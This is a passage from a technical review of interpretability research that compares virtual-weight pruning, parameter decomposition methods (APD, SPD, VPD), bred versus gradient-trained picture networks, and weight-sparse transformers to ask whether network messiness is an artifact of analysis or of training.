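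The weight also does very little damage. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths reliably push "utions" down. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size removes "utions" from the top of the list and puts "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The other top entries are plausible endings in capitals.

This evidence is unusually clean because tokens and output scores have known meanings, so a critic can't blame the confusing connection on a badly trained dictionary of features.

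Size is sometimes a good guide to which weights are helpful. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text lead to the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and they are very helpful. But the largest weights from a feature for the endings of French and other European words lead to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic tokens down, although some harmful weights stay near the top.

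Another feature, which fires on line breaks in lists of declarations in computer code, looks confusing for a different reason. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, while the weight from the line-break token is small. The positions affect the feature both directly and through attention, but these two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. Together, these 5,120 weights (1,024 direct ones and 1,024 for each of four heads) therefore do little more than add a fixed offset. The feature relies on attention to detect that the text is code, and strong negative weights stop it from firing on other kinds of blank space. Listing the paths separately made a simple arrangement look complicated, as the artifact view would predict.

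### How much can go

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights from the whole network, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had held back from training.

| Share kept | Weights kept | Compared with the original 2.9 million | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 63 times | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 34 times | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 17 times | 0.07 |

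A network that guessed uniformly among 4,096 tokens would have a loss of 8.32, and the trained one has a loss of 3.38. Removing 70% of the virtual weights undid about 0.2% of that improvement, and removing 85% undid about 1.4%. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. The predictions became much worse when only 1% of the virtual weights were left, which is about as many weights as the original network has.

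A random sample of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness, shows why this works. The least effective weights hardly affect the loss. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights are mixed. At the top, all the weights are helpful, and in each of the six groups the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense because training puts strong pressure on a harmful weight only if the weight noticeably changes the predictions.

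In a larger sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. If the sample is representative, the network has about 158 million helpful virtual weights, though many have effects too small to distinguish from zero. Counting only the clear cases still leaves tens of millions. Turner and colleagues conclude that a better way of scoring the weights is unlikely to make this version of the network much sparser.

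The helpful weights, however, vary widely in how much they help. The top 2.43% provide 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, and the top 13.6% provide 99%. For the whole network, 2.43% would be about 8 million weights, less than three times the original number. This is the most encouraging figure in the study, but it comes from removing one weight at a time. Nobody has built a network that keeps only those 8 million weights, and removing many weights together could do more damage than we would expect from the separate measurements.

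### Noise, or a very long list

These results support the artifact view to some extent. Nearly half of the visible connections could be removed with almost no harm to the network's performance, and some of the strongest ones reflect nothing the network learned from its data. The total harm from the harmful weights in the sample is also only 8% of the total benefit from the others. An analyst who looked for a purpose in every large weight would be explaining a lot of noise.

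But the pruned network does not have a shorter description than the original. At 16 bits per weight, the original takes 46 million bits. If the 50 million surviving virtual weights are scattered without a pattern, listing their positions takes about 200 million bits, before giving any of their values. Listing the positions of only the best 8 million would still take about 55 million bits.

Having 50 million helpful virtual weights doesn't mean that the network is irreducibly complicated, because the original weights describe the same behaviour far more briefly. Nor does it mean that the network learned 50 million separate things. Suppose 2,000 tokens can end a word and 1,500 can begin a new one. If every word ending raises the score of every word beginning, that makes 3 million helpful virtual weights, more than the network has parameters. No pruning method should remove any of them, but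 one strength and two lists of tokens would describe them all in about 8,200 bits.

Interference can also add to the count of helpful weights. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap between features can be useful when those features tend to occur together. For example, the direction for "December" can help a network reconstruct "Christmas". Interference between related words may therefore be helpful even though the network never had to learn it separately, and Turner and colleagues' definition would then count the resulting weight as real.

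The study provides less evidence about the training view. Turner and colleagues trained the network without weight decay, and its loss was still falling when they stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the mess. Olah and colleagues found that interference in their toy model became more structured with further training but didn't disappear. A wider stream should reduce interference but would make the network larger. Another option is to force most weights to zero during training, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that such networks lose some capability and are difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly as many as the pruned virtual network has.

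### What the scores leave out

The expanded network reproduces the original exactly only because Turner and colleagues add the transcoder's error back in for every token. That error isn't part of any virtual weight, so neither score covers it, and someone reading the virtual weights would not see where it comes from. Some of the transcoder's features are also polysemantic, and the four attention heads probably are too.

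Both scores are also averages over ordinary text, so a weight that is useless there can still matter on an input absent from the training data. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They think it likely that AI safety researchers can mostly ignore these weights, but say they are not fully convinced. If the hypothesis is right, a pruned description that is faithful on ordinary text could still be wrong about these failures.

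The number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features, which makes larger models harder to analyse. A dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion possible pairs. Measuring helpfulness for every weight already took too much compute in a one-layer network. Effectiveness takes less compute to measure, but it doesn't scale well to frontier models either.

Turner and colleagues hope for a better basis that might group tokens by language or part of speech, so that a single connection could replace millions. They haven't found one, but their scores could be used to recognise it, because almost all of its virtual weights should be useless or harmful and the few that remain should be readable. Another way to look for better units is to split up the network's own weights, but they expect interference there too, since those units would still have to communicate through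 the same narrow stream.

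## Splitting a language model's parameters into components

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into vectors and uses those vectors as its units. They add up to the original weights, so in principle the method leaves no error like the transcoder error that Turner and colleagues had to add back in.

Splitting parameters into components is the alternative to SAEs that Bushnaq and Chughtai proposed. It also differs from using a transcoder, a separate and usually wider network that may reach the same result as the original by different steps. Parameter components are less free to do this, because any combination of them is another setting of the original network's weights.

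Vectors in weight space can also span neurons, heads and layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector, with zeros for all the other weights. If that vector is a real unit, removing it should change the output on inputs that require the fact and on no others.

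### From APD to VPD

The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. It adjusts a set of components so that they sum to the network's weights, only a few are needed for any one input, and each is as simple as possible. To decide which components are needed for an input, APD uses gradients to estimate each component's effect and keeps a fixed number with the largest estimated effects.

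This works only for very small networks. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, the analyst has to guess how many components a typical input needs, and gradient-based estimates of a component's effect can be wrong. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method, SPD, that avoids all three problems. It splits each weight matrix separately into small pieces, trains a second network to predict which pieces an input needs, and checks the predictions by removing the other pieces in random amounts.

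Random removals were too weak a test for language models. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2026, also uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging removals. It is the first of the three methods to be applied to a whole language model.

### How the splitting works

The pieces in SPD and VPD are rank-one matrices. Such a matrix measures its input along one direction and writes the result along another. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) from the first section is the sum of two of them:

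- The piece with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5) responds only to the sum of the two inputs.
- The piece with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) responds only to their difference.

For the input (4, 2), the first piece gives (9, 9) and the second gives (1, −1), which add up to the correct (10, 8). When the two numbers in an input are equal, the second piece contributes nothing, so an analyst can remove it for that input. VPD looks for pieces that can be removed in this way on as many inputs as possible.

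1. **Split the matrices.** VPD approximates each weight matrix by a sum of rank-one pieces, which all change during training. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so that features in superposition can each get their own. A remainder makes up any difference between the sum and the original matrix.
2. **Score the pieces.** A second network takes the model's activations as input and gives each piece an importance score g at each token. A score of 0 means that the piece can go without affecting the output, and a score of 1 means that it has to stay whole. The remainder always scores 0.
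3. **Mask them.** VPD multiplies each piece by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with a score of 1 stays at full strength, one with a score of 0.6 can drop as low as 0.6, and one with a score of 0 can have any strength.
4. **Compare the outputs.** VPD runs the model with the masked pieces and measures how far its predictions have moved from the original ones.
5. **Adjust and repeat.** Training changes both the pieces and the scoring network to reduce a loss with five terms.

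| Loss term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions when an optimiser chooses r to do the most damage | Makes unimportant pieces removable even in bad combinations |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the predictions when r is random | Does the same for typical combinations, and keeps training from stalling early on |
| Importance minimality | High importance scores | Keeps the number of pieces per token small |
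| Frequency minimality | Pieces that are important on many tokens | Breaks up pieces that do several jobs |
| Remainder penalty | A large remainder | Makes the pieces add up to the weights |

The fourth term, the frequency term, is included because two unrelated jobs can share a single rank-one piece, for example if both write in the same direction. Suppose such a piece is important on 1,000 tokens, 500 for each job. The importance term is 1,000 for this piece, and it is also 1,000 in total for two separate pieces that are important on 500 tokens each, so it gives no reason to split the jobs. The frequency term multiplies each piece's count by a logarithm that grows with the count. It is 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970, for the single piece and 2 × 500 × log₂(501), or about 8,970, for the two pieces, so it favours the split.

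Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula mostly by trial and error. They also justify it by description length, since a frequently used piece has to be described more precisely to keep the total error small. They aren't confident that it is the best choice, and in some decompositions they still saw signs of pieces with two unrelated functions, one for positive readings and one for negative.

### Two parts that cancel

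Suppose part A of a network adds 3 to the score of the right word and part B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score where it was, so an analyst who removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once could conclude that the network uses neither. Yet removing A alone lowers the score by 3, and removing B alone raises it by 3. VPD requires steady predictions under every combination of removals, including partial ones. With A at 80% and B at 30%, the score is 1.5 too high. Both parts therefore have to count as important. (Self-repair sets the opposite trap, for analysts who remove one head at a time.)

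Random masks will quickly expose a single pair like this, but they can miss a large group. If 50 parts each add 0.1 to a score and another 50 each subtract 0.1, the total is zero when all of them are present or all are removed. Random masks typically move the total about 0.3 away from zero, but an optimiser can push it to 5 by keeping every part that adds and removing every part that subtracts. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition on random masks alone, an optimiser could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random predictions.

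The optimiser can also be too strong. In a network with superposition, circuits that an input doesn't need still add a little interference, which normally almost cancels. An unrestricted optimiser could keep the interference that pushes in one direction and remove the rest, and then nearly every circuit would count as important on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser reuse its masks across many texts, so that it can exploit only faults that recur. They accept that the idle circuits slightly affect the output, and that a description without them is only mostly faithful. The interference that Turner and colleagues expected between such units is still there, and VPD's description is shorter because it leaves that interference out.

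### A toy model with a known answer

The pentagon model from the first section is a good test because its mechanisms are easy to identify. Its matrix W turns five features into two numbers, and each column of W matters only when the corresponding feature is present. W should therefore be split into five pieces with one column each. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, can't find them because it returns at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows.

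Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 candidate components. Five matched the columns of W almost perfectly in direction and to within 1% in length. The other 15 shrank to almost nothing. APD had also found the five directions, but its components were about 11% too short.

When only one feature is present, a single piece accounts for nearly all of W's effect, so describing that effect takes two of W's ten numbers. The five pieces together still contain all ten, so the decomposition shortens the description of what W does on each input but not the description of W itself.

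Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a two-by-two identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of the model. The matrix performs the same operation on every input, so it should split into just two components, both always in use. SPD found two regardless of how many extra candidates it had, while APD failed on this model.

In another toy model, the right decomposition was less obvious. A network with 50 neurons learned to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. APD split the matrix that leads out of the neurons into roughly one component per input, whereas SPD found one large component that every input uses. The researchers hadn't known which to expect. They now think SPD is right, because its components match the original computation more closely and APD probably had the wrong setting for the number of active components. So even a toy model's "known" mechanisms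 can be partly a matter of judgement.

### Nearly ten thousand pieces

For the main experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They did not split the embeddings, but they split the other 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, into 38,912 components. At the end, 9,972 components were still in use, and a token needed an average of 205, or 2.1% of those still in use.

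| Layer | Pieces in use | Needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |

How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which ones are present. The last column below gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached each loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
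|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance scores used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The compute figures look much worse than the losses because late training reduces the loss only slightly. The last 18% of the compute lowered it by about 0.01.

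The 2.72 in the second row is a poor measure of how good the pieces are, because any set of pieces that adds up to the weights would do about as well. Random masks are also a fairly easy test, since a piece with a score of 0 still keeps half its strength on average. The fairest figure for the short description is 2.94, because that version uses only the roughly 205 pieces that the scoring network selects for each token. It predicts text about as well as the original model did after an eighth of its training. When OpenAI researchers replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE, the corresponding figure was 10% of its training, though percentages from such different models are hard to compare.

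The decomposition does far worse when the optimiser has time to search for harmful masks.

| Optimisation steps | Distance from the original predictions (KL divergence, in nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored its input and guessed uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would score at most 10.8 on this measure. After 160 steps, removing only pieces marked as unimportant has made the model much worse than uniform guessing.

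Bushnaq and colleagues think a much more robust decomposition is possible, though they don't want complete robustness, for the reason given above. The lack of robustness matters because they want to combine explanations of how the model handles single inputs into an explanation of the whole model. If two texts need different sets of components, the two sets together should still give the right output on both texts. The masking test is meant to guarantee this, but nobody knows how many steps of optimisation a decomposition must withstand for the guarantee to be good enough in practice.

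### Against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers of the same model. VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active units. This held for three ways of counting units, including one that counts every number in each unit.

However, VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally learn to copy one layer at a time. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions too. In this setup, each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders before it.

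| Method | Rise in loss with the input it was trained on | Rise in loss with the other input |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

With matched objectives, VPD loses its clear lead. The best transcoders beat it under the conditions they were trained for but fail badly under the others. Those trained on activations with errors had apparently learned to correct one another's mistakes as well as to imitate the MLP layers. VPD performs about the same under both conditions. If the goal is a description that follows the model's own steps, this stability matters more than the lowest loss in one test.

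The components are also about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features. The researchers gave a language model judge several texts on which a component or feature was active and one on which it was inactive, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The judge did about equally well for both methods once the researchers ignored importance scores below 0.1.

### Looking back one token

VPD's treatment of attention layers is its most novel part, because a piece can extend over several heads. Once the query and key matrices are written as sums of pieces, each attention score is a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece. The second layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 possible pairs for its six heads.

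One of these pairs is responsible for attending to the previous token, a common behaviour in language models. Several heads in this layer share this behaviour, which researchers would usually credit to a single head. One head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and the others put less there. In the decomposition, they all rely on the same query piece and key piece, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. The model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so the strength of a pair can depend on the distance between tokens. This pair is strong for tokens a few places back and weak or negative further away.

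When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference. An analyst who studied this layer head by head would have found one behaviour spread across several heads, whereas two pieces account for what all of those heads attend to. This supports the view that the messiness is an artifact of how we analyse networks, at least for this behaviour.

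However, the heads are not just copies of each other. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that each head reads from and writes to, and found little more overlap than between random matrices. The heads seem to share a rule for which positions to attend to, but move different information from those positions. The researchers describe this evidence as weak.

Another pair handles phrases such as "it is". Its query piece responds to most forms of "to be" and to similar verbs such as "seems", and its key piece responds to the word "it". The query piece has no effect without a matching key, so it matters mainly when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. A label based only on what activates the query piece would miss this condition. The pair is also imprecise, as a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

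### Six pieces or 150

To study single predictions, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and searched for the smallest set that still gives a particular prediction. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Six pieces are enough if the search only has to preserve this prediction with all other pieces removed, and they suggest a simple explanation. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two detect a verb that a pronoun is likely to follow.

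These six pieces give "her" a probability of 0.895, so they seem to do the task better than the original model. But when an optimiser chooses which of the other pieces to leave in, the probability drops below 0.0005. The six pieces raise the probability of "her" without suppressing the parts of the model that would predict something else.

When the pieces kept by the search must withstand such masks, it keeps 150. The probability of "her" still falls to 0.443 under the worst masks the optimiser found. For "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his", the same search keeps 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the first sentence. The model therefore uses much of the same computation for both sentences, which should help keep an account of many sentences short.

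The three-connection circuit that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 also gives the right answer only when almost everything else in the model has been removed. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this problem affects a large share of published circuits, because most searches never test a circuit with the discarded parts partly present. If they are right, some of the field's shortest explanations are short because they omit most of the computation.

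A list of 150 pieces also doesn't explain the prediction. Arrows between pieces show how strongly one influences another on this input, but nobody could compute the model's output from the arrows alone. The pieces of one MLP matrix all feed into the same neurons and can interact there in complicated ways. In a rough measurement, Bushnaq and colleagues found that many of the strong interactions were within groups of related pieces or involved a few pieces that interact with almost everything. This is encouraging, but the measurement doesn't show how much the interactions affect the output. Some pieces are also hard to interpret. For example, one of the four that carry femaleness is active both on women's names and in scientific text.

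### Surprised faces

If a piece does one job, an analyst should be able to change that job by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a piece in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on the same characters elsewhere. They kept the direction it reads from but replaced the direction it writes to with the one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

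For comparison, they trained small add-ons to the same matrix (LoRA adapters) to produce the same behaviour. An adapter trained on only ten examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. Adapters trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the edit did. The researchers had also picked a task for which the model has unusually specialised pieces. The edit is still useful evidence that the label fits, because it had the predicted effect without using any training examples.

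### Short for a token, long for the model

The 205 pieces that an average token needs contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or about 1 to 3% of the 28 million decomposed weights. A piece of a 768 × 768 attention matrix takes 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers to write down, and a piece of an MLP matrix takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. Given a list of all the pieces, identifying the 205 takes fewer than 3,000 bits.

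That list is long, however. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report its total size, but 9,972 pieces of 1,536 to 3,840 numbers each contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights. According to the published counts, the second layer uses 386 attention pieces and 462 MLP pieces, which contain 2.4 million numbers and replace 7.1 million weights. But this layer uses by far the fewest pieces. If the other layers have the same mix of attention and MLP pieces, the total for the model is almost exactly 28 million numbers, about the same as the number of weights.

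The pieces give a short description of what the network does on each token but, as far as anyone can tell, no shorter description of the whole network. They also reproduce the model less accurately than the weights do, and pruning or rounding the weights would save space at that accuracy too. This doesn't show that the messiness is irreducible, because nobody optimised the list of pieces for its total length. Bushnaq and colleagues do measure description length when they group pieces into larger components, but they count only the length needed to describe what each token uses. They leave out the length of the list itself because the list is described only once, so its length becomes negligible over a large enough dataset. But whether the network has a short description depends on the length of that list.

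The scoring network also adds complexity. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as the matrices it helped to split. An analyst can write down the pieces without it, and could in principle work out which ones matter by removing them. But finding the few pieces that matter for each new token would then take a lot of searching.

### Circuits that never switch off

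VPD separates a model's computations by when they are needed, so it could have trouble separating those that are needed all the time. One reader of the work raised this objection and suspected that the most important circuits are useful on many tokens. For instance, a circuit for pursuing some goal might be active throughout a conversation.

The authors replied that the method can find parts in constant use, and pointed to the pair of pieces for attending to the previous token. They accepted that it would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if all were active on every token of every text. If the circuits are sometimes idle, separating them should lower the training loss, but the authors don't know how well this would work in practice for circuits that are active most of the time.

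The example answers only part of the objection, because finding one behaviour that is always on is easier than separating two such behaviours. In the toy model with the identity matrix, SPD found the right number of constantly active pieces, but many other pairs of directions would have added up to the same matrix. When two jobs always occur together, the method cannot use the data to choose between such pairs. A language model may have few such jobs, though. In the second layer, most pieces are active on only a fraction of tokens.

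### Whether there is one right set of pieces

The number of pieces hardly depends on how many candidates VPD starts with, which is one reason to think that the pieces belong to the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of candidates from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces remained in use each time (by a stricter definition than the one that gave 9,972). Transcoders are prone to feature splitting, and the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

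The pieces, however, vary from run to run. The researchers repeated the decomposition from different random seeds and matched each piece with its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the directions that pieces read from averaged 0.52 and the directions they write to averaged 0.48. Whole pieces scored only 0.28, though untrained ones scored 0.01. On single directions, transcoders trained on final predictions scored slightly lower than VPD, but ordinary transcoders scored much higher, at 0.81.

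Two runs of VPD thus seem to find roughly the same number of components, but not the same components. Better training might make the results match, but Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a network has a range of equally good and equally faithful decompositions. They also note that calling the components a network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models, and they treat whether they do as a philosophical question. The artifact view doesn't need a unique decomposition, because a short description of a network would refute irreducibility even if a different short description existed. Uniqueness would matter more to someone who wants to know whether a given component is part of the model or a product of the method.

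Other definitions of a component could help settle this. Local loss landscape decomposition, which Brianna Chrisman and colleagues proposed in 2025, looks for directions in weight space such that a few of them account for how the output on any one input would respond to tiny changes in the weights. It removes nothing during the search. If it and VPD found the same directions in the same language model, that would be better evidence for those directions than agreement between two runs of either method.

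## Networks evolved or trained to be tidy

Parameter decomposition is a search for better units in a network that is left as it is. To test the training view, researchers instead keep the task and the analysis fixed and change how the network is made. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) did this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with tiny networks that each draw one picture. In the same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did it with language models by forcing almost all of the weights to zero.

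### A skull that people bred

The tidy networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked the most appealing ones, and the site mutated the networks that generated them to produce the next 15. Mutations could change weights or add neurons and connections, so the networks started small and grew. Nobody set a target, and visitors could continue from pictures that others had published. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

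Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's entire behaviour. A researcher can also draw each hidden neuron's response as a picture. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered network that does the same computation, then used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture from random weights to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures look identical. Since the networks have the same architecture, gradient descent could in principle have found the tidy weights.

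In the bred network, the left and right sides match from the early layers on, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Some of Picbreeder's neurons make symmetry easy. One type computes 2e^(−x²) − 1, which is 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so anything that depends on x only through this neuron is the same on both sides. In the trained copy, the two sides match only in the final output. Its hidden neurons show irregular patches and fine ripples that look nothing like a skull.

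The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, one weight opens the skull's mouth and another makes it wink. In the copy, changing a weight distorts the whole picture and almost always breaks the symmetry. Networks for a butterfly and an apple showed the same contrast, and one weight in the bred apple network only swings the stem. Kumar and colleagues say the copy has a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces handle what could be a single regularity, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent.

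A defender of the artifact view could reply that the copy is just as tidy, but along axes that don't line up with its neurons. Two tests checked this. The first redrew each layer along the directions in which its activations vary most, which made the patterns only slightly more orderly. The second changed the weights along random directions. A random direction is still random after a rotation, so if the copy were a rotated version of the bred network, these changes should affect both networks alike. But the bred network's skull stayed symmetrical, while the copy's fell apart again.

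These checks cover only rotations. When the researchers used ReLU neurons throughout, the ripples in the hidden neurons cancelled out in the final picture, much as the uneven contributions of the modular addition neurons add up to a smooth integral. A method that groups neurons might therefore reveal more order in the copy than these checks did.

Still, two networks with the same architecture and output differ greatly inside, as the training view predicts. The bred network is a short description of what the copy draws but not of how, so it doesn't refute the irreducible view for the copy. It does show that a network can draw the skull without being so complicated.

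Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning made the difference. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before anything resembled a face, and later mutations built on it. Gradient descent optimized for the skull from the start. This fixed target may matter more than the choice of algorithm. In a 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, the same kind of evolution produced more bloated networks when it was set to reproduce existing Picbreeder images.

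### Three small pictures

Three pictures are a small sample of the thousands on Picbreeder, but an earlier study led by Joost Huizinga found that well-organised networks were common there, so the skull is probably not a fluke. The weight test is harder to defend, because breeding favoured nearly the same property that the test measures. Breeders chose among mutated networks, and a network whose mutations mostly gave ugly blobs would have left few descendants. The copy's training, by contrast, rewarded only matching pixels.

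Learning one picture is also very different from learning a language. The copy was trained on every pixel, so it could learn each half of the face separately without losing accuracy. Learning symmetry once might be easier for a network that had to draw thousands of skulls. Kumar and colleagues leave open both this possibility and the possibility that a late cleanup, like the one in the modular addition network, sometimes removes the mess.

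Their evidence from large models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for different objects. GPT-4 can do both, which may mean that the procedures merged or just that more of them now work. The researchers also cite the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models. That example looks weaker now that Feucht and colleagues have found reuse like the bred skull's in Llama, tracing its sums for both months and plain numbers to one small group of neurons.

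### What happens when the networks learn something new

If the difference between the two skulls matters, it should affect more than how the neurons look. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) trained both kinds of network on only one region of the picture. They gradually moved the target towards a changed picture, such as a skull with an open mouth, and then back. After 30 rounds, the bred network still drew the rest of the face well, while the face drawn by the gradient-trained network had decayed. The bred networks also forgot less in three similar tests with the butterfly and the apple. But when the new target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds forgot a lot.

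A smaller example shows why. The function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so a network can compute this sum and multiply it by one weight, k. If it then learns a new slope from positive numbers alone, changing k also gives the right slope for negative numbers. A network that has learned the two halves separately has no such weight, and training on one half can make it less accurate on the other. Lehman and Stanley built a network with the shared weight k by hand, and it forgot much less than trained ones as long as the slope changed in small steps.

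Most of the new pictures in these tests came from varying weights in the bred networks, which gave those networks an advantage. With two targets from an image editor, the bred skull at first changed more than the trained one, and its pixel error fell below the trained skull's only after between 26 and 67 rounds.

Gradient descent can also produce tidier networks if researchers specify the desired regularity in the loss. Lehman and Stanley added a penalty for neurons that respond differently to mirror-image points, which cut forgetting in the butterfly network by 47%, while a penalty for the wrong symmetry increased forgetting. These results support the training view more directly than the bred networks do, because only the training loss changed. But someone had to know about the symmetry in advance, and forgetting is at best an indirect measure of description length.

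### Training with most weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a training constraint that requires no knowledge of what the model should learn. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can return if it becomes large enough. With so few nonzero weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

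The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could do it with all other nodes frozen at their average activations. A node is a single neuron, or one coordinate that a layer reads, writes or uses for attention. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. When the sparse and dense models had equal loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

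Some of that gap may come from the choice of units. Arora and colleagues found that counting residual stream coordinates as nodes makes a dense model's circuits look larger. In a sparse model, the zero weights make those coordinates meaningful.

### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. One sparse model handles this with 12 nodes and 9 connections:

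1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark. A second is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the last token of the string attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the last token.
4. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative one raises the score of a single mark.

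This is a complete account of the circuit, down to individual weights. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so they probably do other things too.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and the intact model did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

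### Circuits that the search can invent

Not all of the small circuits are as trustworthy as these two. Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on three language tasks. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits in two of them, but the advantage was weaker in the third. He then tried a nonsense task where the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, although the model is unlikely to have learned such a rule. The ordinary version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

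In another test, Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that mention one man and one woman, in which the right pronoun refers to the first person. When both people had the same gender, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. They apparently picked the opposite of the second person's gender, which works only when the two genders differ. Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average activations. Using zeros gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. He concludes that the search is at fault and that the results are only weak evidence about sparse training. The 16-fold difference remains uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter search.

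Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the problem by removing one weight and leaving the rest of the network intact. They record where the predictions change and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else must undo at most 25%. The rule may apply to no more than half of all tokens, and it must also work on new text.

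| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable short rule |
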